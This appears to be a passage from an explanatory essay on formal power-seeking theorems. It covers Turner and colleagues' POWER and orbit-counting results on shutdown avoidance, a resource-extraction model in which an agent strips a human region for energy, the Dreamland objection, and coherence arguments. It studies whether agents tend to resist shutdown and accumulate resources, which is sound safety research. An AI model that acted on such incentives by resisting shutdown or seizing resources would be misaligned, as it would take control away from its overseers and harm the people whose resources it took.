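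Swapping the rewards of the off state and A turns each odd-numbered row in the table into the row below it. In the first two pairs, this turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. In the last pair, both reward functions favour staying on, and no pair has two that favour shutdown, so the majority favour staying on.

Whether most of the reward functions favor staying on depends on the agent's patience. At a discount rate of 0.3, the fifth row favors shutdown, which is worth 2, over staying on, which is worth 1.6, because the later reward in B no longer makes up for the step in A. The table then splits three to three, and the whole orbit splits 12 to 12.

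A tie can also occur in an orbit at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose one state has a reward of −1 and the others have 0. If the penalty is on the start state, the two choices are equally good. They are also equally good if it is on B, because the agent can stay on and remain in A. Staying on is better if the penalty is on the off state, and shutdown is better if it is on A. The orbit therefore has one reward function that favours each choice and two that favour neither. Thorstad restates the definition with a strict inequality between the two counts, which would make the theorems false in orbits like this one. The original definition allows the counts to be equal.

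### Why the larger set of options never loses

Proposition 6.6 in the paper generalises this pairing to POWER. Suppose the options available from state *s* contain a copy of the non-dominated options available from another state, *s*′, meaning that swapping some states in pairs turns those non-dominated options into part of the set available from *s*. Then, for every discount rate, the POWER of *s* is at least as great as that of *s*′ for most distributions with bounded rewards.

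The two rooms meet this condition. In the left room, an agent in the lower position can stay there or alternate between the two positions. Swapping each position in the left room with the corresponding one in the right room turns these into options the agent has in the right room. There, the agent can also move to the upper position and stay, which it can't do in the left room.

The proof begins by relabelling the states and the rewards together, which leaves the value of every option unchanged. Let φ be the swap. The smaller set has the same value under 𝒟 as its copy has under φ·𝒟. Since the larger set contains this copy, it is worth at least as much:

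$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s')\le\text{POWER}_{\varphi\cdot\mathcal D}(s).$$

Performing the swap twice puts everything back, so the same inequality holds with 𝒟 and φ·𝒟 exchanged. Now suppose that 𝒟 gives the smaller set strictly more POWER. Combining the inequalities gives

$$\text{POWER}_{\varphi\cdot\mathcal D}(s')\le\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s)<\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s')\le\text{POWER}_{\varphi\cdot\mathcal D}(s),$$

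so φ·𝒟 gives the larger set strictly more. Every member of the orbit that favours the smaller set therefore has a partner that favours the larger one. Different members have different partners, because undoing the swap recovers the original member. There must then be at least as many members that favour the larger set.

Proposition 6.9 applies the same method to actions. Suppose the options that follow action *a* contain a copy of those that follow *a*′. Then, for most distributions, *a* leads to states with at least as much POWER on average, provided that the agent can't return to its current state after taking *a*′. For most distributions, *a* is also at least as likely to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach either set of options from its current state only by taking *a*, *a*′ or an action with exactly the same effects. This second condition is needed because an optimal action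 has to do at least as well as every alternative, so the swap must not affect any third choice the agent has.

In the two-room example, these conditions hold for going right rather than left. A reward function that makes shutdown the unique best choice favours neither room, and swapping the rooms does not affect shutdown.

The options also have to match step by step. Under shutdown, the agent is in the same state from the first step onwards, but it has to pass through an entrance to reach a position in either room. Swapping states cannot turn a path that immediately repeats one state into a path that visits two. The proposition therefore supports ranking going right above going left, but not going left above shutdown, although Thorstad uses his version for both rankings at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues say the symmetries it requires are hard to satisfy. Their further results,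 for agents that care only about long-run average reward, avoid this timing problem, and they apply those results to shutdown and to the video game Pac-Man.

### How much the count establishes

Since the propositions hold in every orbit, they also hold for every symmetric distribution over reward functions. However such a distribution weights the orbits, the larger set of options is at least as likely as the smaller one to be strictly better.

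The result still depends on how the model divides the world into states, because the permutations treat each state as one item. It also doesn't apply when resisting shutdown is a gamble between the best and the worst ending, because swapping states can't turn a certain outcome into a gamble. The propositions therefore don't rule out the earlier result that a symmetric distribution can make almost any share of agents resist shutdown.

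Each comparison also involves only two states. Turner and colleagues show that shutdown has no more POWER than the left room for most distributions, and that the left room has no more than the right room for most distributions. They point out in a footnote that this doesn't establish the whole ranking for most distributions, because the two comparisons need not hold for the same members of an orbit. If each held for 60% of members, both could hold together for as few as 20%.

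The propositions also don't give the size of the majority. They imply only that the larger set is at least as good for at least half the members of each orbit, counting ties. If the larger set has an extra non-dominated option, the paper rules out the opposite claim, that the smaller set wins or draws in every orbit. For discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, it also proves a strict advantage when rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution. But that advantage may be small. In the four-state example with uniform draws, staying on is better with probability 1/2 + γ/6, which is 65% at a discount rate of 0.9 and 55% at 0.3. At 0.3, the orbit of 0, 1, 2 and 3 is still an exact tie.

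The paper raises but doesn't answer the question of whether an environment in which a million different swaps work would produce a stronger tendency than one with a single swap. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes later work that puts lower bounds on the size of the majority.

An action that leads to more POWER may not be optimal for most goals. An appendix to the 2021 paper gives an example in which an agent can go north or north-east. With uniform independent rewards and γ equal to 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4, the average for the best of three draws, and going north-east leads to a POWER of 2/3, the average for the best of two. But the northern state offers the same two long-run options as the north-eastern one, plus a third, so going north is a detour for goals that rank one of the shared options highest. Going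 north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for going north-east. POWER averages how well the agent can do, whereas the probability of being optimal depends on how often one action beats the other.

Finally, the vote uses what Turner and colleagues call the counting measure, which gives every member of an orbit equal weight, however likely people are to specify it. In the four-state example with γ = 0.9, 16 reward functions favour staying on and eight favour shutdown. If developers were three times as likely to produce each of the eight as each of the 16, the count would still be 16 to 8, but 60% of the agents they built would do better by accepting shutdown.

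In the introduction to his dissertation, Turner went much further than the theorems and predicted that "most possible formal objectives" would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorems could support part of this prediction if taking over the world gave the agent a set of options that contained a copy of the options it would otherwise have. However, they apply only to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can observe the current state, and the 2021 paper cautions that they don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

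## How unequal options in an environment produce convergence

Turner's theorems don't assume that different goals have anything in common. Shuffling rewards among states at random produces goals with no shared content, yet most of them can still favour the same choice. The tendency comes from the environment, and Turner describes this part of his dissertation as investigating how an environment's structure encourages power-seeking. For example, if accepting shutdown led to a choice of nine endings and staying on led to one, random goals would favour accepting shutdown nine times out of ten.

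### Average reward and lasting outcomes

To avoid requiring options that match step by step, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. No finite stretch of time affects that average, so all that matters is the pattern the agent eventually settles into. They represent each pattern by the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in each state, which they call a recurrent state distribution. The set of patterns available from state *s* is

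$$\text{RSD}(s)=\left\{\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)\;:\;\pi\text{ is a policy}\right\},$$

where **f** is the discounted visit distribution. In the environment with two rooms, five patterns can be uniquely best. The agent can settle in shutdown, in either position on the right or in the lower position on the left, or it can alternate between the two positions on the left.

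Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of patterns, *L* and *K*, that are available from the same state. It has two conditions:

1. Swapping some states in pairs turns *K* into part of *L*.
2. The patterns in *L* and *K* share no states with any other non-dominated pattern.

If both hold, then

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(L,\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(K,\text{average}).$$

Each side is the probability that some policy with the highest average reward ends up in the set, and "most" is counted within each orbit. If *L* also contains a non-dominated pattern outside the copy of *K*, the opposite inequality fails. The proof uses the same kind of pairing as before, and the second condition ensures that the swap doesn't change the value of any rival pattern.

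For example, let *K* contain only shutdown and *L* contain the two patterns in the left room. Swapping shutdown with the lower left position turns *K* into part of *L*, and the remaining patterns use only the right room. Going left therefore never loses the vote to shutdown. This doesn't follow from Proposition 6.9. If the rewards are independent uniform draws, the best pattern has about a 47% chance of being in the right room, a 29% chance of being in the left room, and a 24% chance of being shutdown.

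### Avoiding immediate death in Pac-Man

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single lasting state. Suppose the agent can reach state *x* and remain there forever, and can do the same in at least one other state. Then

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average}),$$

so ending up somewhere other than *x* never loses the vote. If there is a third state in which the agent can remain, the opposite inequality fails.

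The corollary is about where an agent settles, and the agent may pass through other states on the way. A robot that can stop anywhere in a room tends not to stay forever on one particular spot, but it may well cross that spot. An agent can't leave shutdown, however, so it can avoid settling there only by never entering.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. They keep the maze, the ghosts and the rules of movement, but replace the usual score with an arbitrary reward function over the game's states. In their example, moving left gets Pac-Man killed at once, while the other directions lead to thousands of lasting outcomes. The corollary implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left. If the agent could settle in any of a thousand states, including this immediate "game over", and their rewards were independent continuous draws, "game over" would be the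 best state at most 0.1% of the time.

The "game over" state shows the final configuration of the game, so dying later in a different position counts as a different ending. The result is therefore about avoiding immediate death, and doesn't show that most reward functions favour keeping Pac-Man alive indefinitely.

A preference for an ending leads to a preference for an action only under a further condition. If two actions lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action with the larger set tends to be average-optimal and to lead to more POWER. Turner and colleagues expect such choices to be fairly common where actions are irreversible. Environments also often contain similar parts, such as rooms with the same layout, which provide these copies.

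### Taking resources from regions the agent doesn't value

Turner and colleagues don't represent resources separately in their results, and they only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An earlier paper, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), models resources directly. It divides the world into *n* regions, each with finitely many possible states. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources in a region determine which actions are available there. An action can change the region's state and consume, return or produce resources. Regions affect each other only through the agent's shared pool of resources.

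The agent's utility depends on the final state of the world and is a sum over regions:

$$U(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i).$$

The agent always chooses a feasible strategy with the highest utility. It is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is the same for every state of that region.

The theorems rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in one region that each return at least the resources put into them, with at least one also producing something new. It is meant to represent activities such as building solar panels. If the agent is indifferent to a region that contains a cheap lunch, and the cheap lunch uses only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, Theorem 1 implies that at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. Other optimal strategies might leave the region alone.

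Theorem 2 gives conditions under which extraction is necessary. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose there is a strategy *b* for the other regions and a cheap lunch *c* in region *i* such that:

- *c* uses only resources that *b* leaves spare;
- at each step, the net yield of *c* supplies the additional resources that *b* needs;
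- *U*(*b*) > *u*.

If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal strategy then includes an action that produces new resources there. Any strategy without such an action gets at most *u* from the other regions, while a strategy that combines *b* and *c* gets more. Nothing that happens in region *i* can make up the difference, because the agent values all of that region's states equally.

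Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region. If Δᵢ is the difference between the agent's best and worst utilities for region *i*, the same conclusion holds when *U*(*b*) > *u* + Δᵢ. In *From the MIRI Blog*, Bensinger (2015) summarises the model by saying that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to if the resources are useful enough to outweigh what it takes to extract them. The model has no separate term for what extraction takes, but a process that uses many resources may fail to return them or to supply what *b* needs.

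Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a world divided into regions of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and produces one unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by that region's weight, added up across regions.

Suppose the region where humans live contains four 1s, another region with a weight of 1 contains four 0s, and the agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the human region alone, it can burn two of the 0s and change the other two to 1s, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four human bits, it can change all four 0s to 1s, for a utility of 4. An agent that gives the human region no weight therefore burns the bits. If the human region has weight *w*, Theorem 3 guarantees that the agent extracts some resources from it when 4 > 2 + 4*w*, or *w* < 1/2. When *w* is greater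 than 1/2, the agent does best by leaving the human region alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent in their toy world doesn't leave the human region alone, whatever its values, because it either rearranges the region or strips it for energy. That conclusion is too strong for a region that already has the arrangement the agent wants, such as the four 1s when *w* is greater than 1/2.

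The theorems also don't estimate what share of goals they cover. Theorem 2 applies to every agent that is indifferent to a region and can benefit from its resources. But if a random process drew the agent's utility for each state of the region separately from a continuous distribution, exact indifference would have probability zero. The result would then depend on Theorem 3 and on how much the agent could gain elsewhere.

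Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that it is unsurprising that agents who don't care about humanity would treat it badly, and compares this to how he treats coffee beans. He adds that designers assign the weights, and that if they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would tend to move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to readers who find Omohundro's argument obvious, and they recommend choosing utility functions that give the agent the right incentives in human regions.

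Benson-Tilsen and Soares's more substantial reply is to people who expect an indifferent superintelligent agent to leave Earth alone because space has more resources. The agent could take the resources in both places, so anyone defending the prediction would have to argue that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's. They find this implausible, noting that each square metre of land gets about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day.

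### When the asymmetry disappears

The advantage of staying on depends on shutdown making other lasting outcomes unreachable. If every lasting outcome remains reachable from every state, no choice changes the highest average reward the agent can get. For example, if the operators always restart the agent ten steps after shutting it down and return it to the same situation, accepting shutdown doesn't reduce the long-run average reward it can get. A discounting agent may still lose some value, but with γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about 0.1 on the per-step scale used for POWER, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90.

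Reversibility also explains how gaining power can be a detour. In the earlier example, going north kept all the lasting options available to the north-east and added a third, but it was optimal for only a third of reward functions. The extra option is worth nothing if one of the other two has a higher reward, which happens two thirds of the time with independent draws. In the remaining third of cases, with uniform draws, it improves the best available reward by an average of 1/4. Averaging over all cases gives

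$$\frac23\times0+\frac13\times\frac14=\frac1{12},$$

which is exactly the difference between the two POWER values of 3/4 and 2/3.

Turner and colleagues liken POWER to a mean and the probability of being optimal to something like a median. If going north is a detour that is slightly worse for most goals but much better for a few, it can lead to more POWER even though it is optimal for only a minority of goals. A fork with separate endings rules out this kind of detour, because an agent that wants an ending on one side can't reach it from the other.

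Irregular chance events can also prevent the theorem from applying, even when they make little practical difference. Suppose each of the nine endings available after staying on has a 1% chance of turning into the same broken state. Swapping states can't turn the certainty of shutdown into a 99:1 gamble, so Theorem 6.13 no longer covers the choice. But under independent uniform draws, the probability that shutdown is best rises only from 10% to 10.4%. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes for future work.

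### Dreamland

Thorstad proposes reversing the conclusion about shutdown by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available in either room. By the same reasoning that supported going right rather than left, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland over either room. Its states could represent harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

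In the example with nine other endings, suppose Dreamland provides *N* lasting states with independently drawn utilities. The best ending is then in Dreamland with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+9}.$$

This is 50% for nine dream states and 99% for 891. The formula matches the earlier result for splitting shutdown into several outcomes, but here the agent's situation has really changed, because it can now choose between dreams.

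Thorstad uses the case to pose a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could avoid the supposed threat by giving agents that option. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, we can't predict its choice by counting states. In that case, we also couldn't predict much about whether an agent will avoid shutdown by representing shutdown as one state with no exit.

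Accepting the first alternative is consistent with the theorems, but it provides little reassurance about any particular agent. If an agent is rewarded only for making paperclips, a million added sheep-counting states would all have no reward. Dreamland would attract it only if the designers had changed its rewards or training had given high rewards to some of the dream states. The same objection applies to counting the endings available after staying on, because a million more of them make no difference to an agent that doesn't value any of them more than shutdown.

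One reply is that theorists aren't free to invent states, because the agent's inputs determine which states its reward function can distinguish. If every dream produces the same input, Dreamland can be treated as one state. But Thorstad could give the agent a visible count of the sheep, so that a reward function could distinguish between dreams. We would still have no reason to expect the agent to care about the count.

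### When many similar states count as few

We can state the second half of the dilemma more precisely using correlated utilities. If the dreams always have the same utility as each other, they count as a single outcome, as the nine versions of shutdown did earlier. More generally, suppose the dreams fall into *g* groups and the other endings into *h* groups. If all the endings in a group have the same utility, and each group's utility is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability that the best ending is a dream is *g*/(*g* + *h*).

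| Groups of dream states | Groups of other endings | Probability that a dream is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 99% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to the whole orbit, so they still hold for these distributions. But permuting the states splits up the groups. Other members of the orbit might give one dream the same value as running a factory and another the same value as writing a book. A result that holds for most members of the orbit is therefore little evidence about an agent whose values do group the dreams together.

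Even a slightly imperfect correlation can remove most of the advantage of having many dream states. Suppose the utilities follow a bell curve, every pair of dream states has a correlation of 0.99, and the nine other endings are independent. With a million dream states, the probability that a dream is best is roughly 20%, compared with more than 99.99% if the dreams were independent too.

The same correction can shrink the advantage of staying on. Many of the states an agent could reach by staying on differ only in details irrelevant to its goal, such as where it stores its records. If the nine other endings fall into three groups, shutdown ranks first 25% of the time instead of 10%. If they fall into one group, neither choice has an advantage.

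This doesn't make Dreamland equivalent to staying on. Dreamland lets the agent choose between sheep counts, whereas staying on may let it affect factories, scientific research and other people. For goals that concern the outside world, staying on probably provides more distinct groups of endings. To show that it does, we have to say which differences the agent's goals are sensitive to, and we can't learn that by counting the states in the model.

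Some goals sort even a very large number of endings into just two groups. Suppose an agent cares only whether it ever finds the factors of one particular number, and that it could find them if it stayed on. Shutdown is one of the endings in which it doesn't find them. If the agent is equally likely to prefer either group, staying on is strictly better half the time. The rest of the time, staying on and shutting down are equally good, because the agent can stay on without factoring the number.

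## Goals over states and goals over histories

Some goals depend on histories, or whole sequences of events, and not only on the final state of the world. For example, an agent might want to find the factors of a number at some point. If it finds them, it has achieved its goal, even if all records of them later disappear and the world ends up in the same state as if it had never looked. The phrase "most goals" doesn't specify whether to count goals like this, and that choice can change the share of goals that favour accepting shutdown from 0.1% to 50%.

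### What a goal can assign value to

The domain of a utility function is the set of things it assigns numbers to. Suppose an agent acts for *T* steps. At each step, it takes an action from a set *A* and then receives an observation from a set *O*. If *S* is the set of states the world could end up in, the agent's utility function could take any of these forms:

$$u:S\to\mathbb R,\qquad u:O^T\to\mathbb R,\qquad u:(A\times O)^T\to\mathbb R.$$

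A function that scores only the final state gives the same score to every route to that state. A function over sequences of observations can score two routes to the same state differently if the agent observes something different along the way. A function over sequences of actions and observations can also score them differently if the agent acted differently but observed the same things.

For example, suppose the agent controls a lamp. At step one, it can accept shutdown or stay on. If it stays on, it makes *n* more yes/no choices, each determining whether the lamp is lit or dark during that step. If it accepts shutdown, the operators disconnect it from the lamp and it sees only a blank screen from then on. Its program still issues a yes or a no at every step, but these commands have no effect.

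If goals are about final states, there are three states to value: disconnected, lit and dark. If each state's value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is best for a third of goals, however many choices the agent would otherwise have had.

If goals are about observation histories, there is one blank history and 2ⁿ sequences of lit and dark. Shutdown is then best with probability

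$$\frac{1}{2^n+1}.$$

If the history also includes the ineffective commands, each side has 2ⁿ histories, and shutdown is best for half of all goals.

| Domain | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Observation histories | 33% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Action and observation histories | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agent has the same abilities in every row. The rows don't contradict each other, even though the largest domain includes every goal that ignores the ineffective commands. With *n* = 2, a goal over action and observation histories consists of eight utilities, and it ignores the ineffective commands only if it gives the same utility to all four histories that follow shutdown. If the utilities are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that those four are equal is zero. The goals behind the 20% figure therefore have zero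 volume in the larger space.

### Why counting actions removes the tendency

The pairing method that Turner and colleagues used for reward functions also explains the 50%. If we pair each history that begins with accepting shutdown with the one that begins with staying on and continues with the same commands, then swap their utilities, every goal that favours shutdown becomes one that favours staying on, and vice versa. So each orbit splits exactly in half between the two kinds of goal, apart from ties.

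The same argument works for any two first actions in any deterministic environment where the agent has the same number of actions at every step, even if one action gives the agent control of a factory and the other leaves it with nothing. Under independent draws, every complete sequence of actions has the same chance of being best, so an agent with a randomly drawn goal of this kind would typically take a sequence of actions that looked random.

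Chance events can make shutdown better for more than half of goals. Suppose an agent that stays on sees the result of a fair coin toss and then makes one yes/no choice, while an agent that accepts shutdown issues one ineffective command without seeing a toss. If utilities are drawn uniformly, shutdown is better for 19/36 of goals, or about 53%. After shutdown, the agent can obtain the better of two utilities. If it stays on, its expected utility is the average of two such maxima, which is less likely to be very high.

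The even split also depends on the convention that a disconnected agent keeps acting. Formal models usually have the agent choose an action at every step, even in a state where no action does anything. But if shutdown stops the program, the agent issues no more commands, and there is again one switched-off history against 2ⁿ others.

A reward function gives the same reward to the same observation whenever it occurs, which leaves only three numbers to draw in the lamp example, for blank, lit and dark. An agent that stays on does best by keeping the lamp in whichever condition has the higher reward, so only two of the 2ⁿ lamp histories can be uniquely best. Shutdown is best for a third of these reward functions, as it was for goals over final states. With *n* = 10, an unrestricted goal over observation histories has 1,025 independent numbers, and most of the advantage of staying on came from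 giving each history its own value.

### Coherence and the claim that any behaviour is optimal

The choice of domain also matters for a common argument about advanced AI that relies on coherence. An agent's preferences are coherent if they satisfy a set of axioms, of which the best known are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes:

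- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*.
- Continuity: if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

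An agent that satisfies all four acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work shaped many early arguments about AI risk, used this idea to predict the behaviour of powerful systems. He argued, in a passage quoted in Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), that violating coherence leads to self-defeating choices, and that strong enough optimisation should eliminate any violations humans could predict. Readers who accept that utility maximisers tend to seek power can easily conclude that powerful AI systems will tend to seek it too.

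Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this inference. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah argued that maximising some utility function doesn't imply being goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. Shah left "goal-directed" as an intuitive notion.

The construction behind the first premise is simple. Take any policy π, and define

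$$u_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if every action in }h\text{ is the one }\pi\text{ would take at that point}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever chance events occur, and no policy can do better. In a deterministic environment, the utility function amounts to giving 1 to the history that π produces and 0 to all the others. A robot that twitches at random maximises a function of this kind, and so does an agent that accepts shutdown immediately and issues no further yes commands.

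A constant utility function would also make every behaviour optimal, but only because all behaviours would tie. Shah's construction instead ranks the chosen behaviour above any that would differ from it in a situation that could arise. The research organisation AI Impacts accepts in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any observed history is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate that history above every other.

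Coherence alone therefore can't rule out an agent that accepts shutdown. But Shah's construction shows only that a suitable utility function exists, not how common such functions are. A tendency among goals can exist even if every behaviour is optimal for at least one of them. For example, if the lamp agent has two choices after staying on, some coherent agent ranks each of the five observation histories first, but only 20% of strict rankings put shutdown first.

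These shares are the same for coherent preferences as for the utility functions that represent them. If we relabel the outcomes in a coherent set of preferences, the new set is also coherent, and the original utility function, relabelled in the same way, represents it. Turner and colleagues' method of counting permutations therefore also applies to preferences over outcomes of any kind, including histories.

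So coherence can be evidence about behaviour, but only when combined with a domain and a measure. Suppose an observer learns that the lamp agent has coherent preferences, and spreads their credence as if the value of each history were drawn independently. With *n* = 10, if the preferences are over observation histories, the observer should be 99.9% confident that the agent does better by staying on. If they are over action and observation histories, the observer should be 50% confident. These figures depend mostly on what the observer believes about the agent's possible goals, which the coherence axioms don't specify.

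### Why restricting goals to states doesn't settle the matter

No coherence theorem requires a utility function to be over states of the world rather than over what Ngo calls world-trajectories, meaning complete courses of events. Defending the inference by saying that real agents care about states therefore adds an assumption, one that Yudkowsky's own example also seems to make. In that example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley and a third $50 to return to San Francisco, and ends up $150 poorer in the same city. Ngo observes that this is a mistake for someone who cares about being in a particular city, but not for someone who likes going round in a circle.

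Restricting goals to states also excludes some ordinary ones. One of Ngo's examples is an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. Evidence of earlier readings may disappear, so there may be no single state that shows whether the author has succeeded. Another example, which Ngo credits to Shah, is a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and wouldn't be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo adds that people who follow moral rules or try to act virtuously care about how they act as well as what results, and that almost everyone does this to some extent.

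He also argues that states can be just as permissive as histories. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, may be sunburned and remembers the journey. If those details distinguish one state from another, the traveller never returned to the original state and so never made inconsistent choices between the same options. People usually ignore such details, but the axioms don't require an agent to ignore them.

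Suppose that in the lamp example a logbook records whether the lamp was lit at each of *n* steps. There are then 2ⁿ possible final states after staying on, instead of two. With *n* = 10, the share of state-based goals that favour shutdown drops from 33% to 0.1%. If a second logbook records the commands that the agent issues after being disconnected, the share rises to 50%. Counting goals over states therefore raises the earlier problem of how finely to divide the outcomes.

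Ngo concludes that a claim about coherent behaviour has real content only if it groups outcomes by the features people consider important, excluding features that extend over time. The standard coherence arguments do not support a claim restricted in this way, so he prefers to discuss goal-directedness, which he admits is subjective. In a later note, he says he is no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for trajectories, are useful, but he stands by the broad argument.

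Not all of Ngo's examples weaken the case for convergence. An agent that wants people to read a book every year for a thousand years has good reasons to survive, protect copies of the book and acquire resources. Its reasons may be stronger than those of an agent that cares only about how things are next Tuesday. Ngo also mentions Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services that are bounded in the time they take and the resources they use. This constraint is also about a history, but it discourages the agent from gathering resources. Knowing that a goal is about histories therefore isn't enough to tell whether it encourages or discourages the convergent subgoals.

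### Replies based on simplicity and training

Most of the goals in the 50% calculation have no pattern. With *n* = 10, each assigns unrelated values to 2,048 histories, and half of those histories differ from one another only in commands that did nothing. Defenders of convergence can reasonably reply that simple goals over histories may still favour power. For example, an agent that wants to keep the lamp lit for as long as possible has a goal over histories, and must itself stay on to achieve it.

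Not every simple goal is like that. An agent that wants to issue as many yes commands as possible can do so just as well after the operators disconnect it. One that wants never to disobey the operators will accept shutdown if they ask. All three goals have short descriptions, so weighting goals by simplicity breaks the even split but doesn't guarantee which side gets more weight. That depends on whether short descriptions tend to mention effects in the world or the agent's own conduct. When people talk about goals, they probably have effects in mind more often than conduct, but favouring effects for that reason is a judgement about the measure and doesn't follow from simplicity.

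A modest judgement of this kind can make a large difference. Suppose an observer gives 90% credence to the agent having a goal that ignores ineffective commands, with independent draws over observation histories, and spreads the other 10% over action and observation histories in the same way. With *n* = 10, the probability that shutdown is best is

$$0.9\times\frac{1}{1025}+0.1\times\frac12\approx5\%.$$

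The goals that ignore ineffective commands had no volume in the larger space, but an observer can still think the agent probably has one of them.

It also matters whether simplicity is measured for the agent or for its goal, because a simple agent can appear to have an extremely complicated goal. A program that chooses yes or no by tossing a coin is very short, but a utility function that makes one particular record of the program's choices uniquely best usually needs about one bit of description per choice, or about a million bits after a million choices. One could shorten the description by adding a note to the history whenever the agent acts at random and letting the utility function count these notes. Similar notes could describe any other way of making decisions, such as following a rule or choosing the first option in alphabetical order. A distribution over goals is then effectively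 a distribution over decision procedures, and calling them all utility functions adds little.

Another reply appeals to how agents are trained. Developers mostly reward results in the world, such as finished tasks, and training that scores where an agent ends up will penalise paying $150 to travel in a circle. An agent trained this way is unlikely to care about a patternless sequence of ineffective commands, which is a good reason to give such goals little weight. But this is an empirical claim about training, and the coherence axioms don't imply it. Developers can also score the way an agent does its work, for example by penalising it for disobeying an instruction, which would give weight to goals that mention actions.

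### Coherence as a pressure on agents

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that even if coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directed behaviour, the process of becoming coherent might tend to produce it. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She argues that coherence constrains behaviour together with the preferences inside the agent. An outside observer can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent did, but this doesn't make the agent's actual preferences consistent.

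For example, suppose the traveller does care about which city they live in, and pays for the round trip because different parts of their mind take over on different days. They have lost $150 by their own standards. If they notice, they have a reason to settle on a ranking of the cities and stop paying to move around. They would then choose more consistently between destinations, which would make them more goal-directed in Grace's sense. Someone who enjoys the circular journey has no such reason to change.

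The pressure therefore acts on the preferences an agent starts with. If these are partly about outcomes and partly in conflict, making them consistent may well produce an agent that pursues outcomes more effectively. An agent whose preferences are entirely about how to act may instead come to follow its rules more reliably, including a rule about accepting shutdown. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* takes a middle position similar to Grace's. It accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but maintains that the argument misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Arguments of this kind could show that goals about outcomes are more common among real agents, but they would not change the share of such goals among all coherent preferences.

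### Goals that no single utility function represents

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales later made different criticisms of the coherence theorems. Their objection to the assumption of complete preferences is the most relevant to which goals to count. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. For example, it may have no preference between shutdown and a lit lamp, and still have none after the operators make shutdown slightly more attractive. An indifferent agent would choose the improved shutdown. No single utility function can represent the incomplete preferences, because it would have to give the two options equal utility, and improving one would then make it preferred.

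Such an agent can avoid exploitation by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Without this rule, it could trade the improved shutdown for the lit lamp and then trade the lamp for ordinary shutdown, which it likes less than the improved shutdown. Avoiding sure losses therefore doesn't require it to have complete preferences. A space that contains one utility function per agent leaves out agents like this.

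Including them can change the count. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and may choose any option unless some alternative is better according to both. Let *N* = 2ⁿ + 1 be the number of observation histories in the lamp example, and draw both functions independently. Shutdown is equally likely to be in each position from first to last according to the first function. If it is in position *k*, it is permitted only if it beats the *k* − 1 histories above it according to the second function, which has probability 1/*k*. The probability that the agent may accept shutdown is therefore

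$$\frac1N\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1N\right).$$

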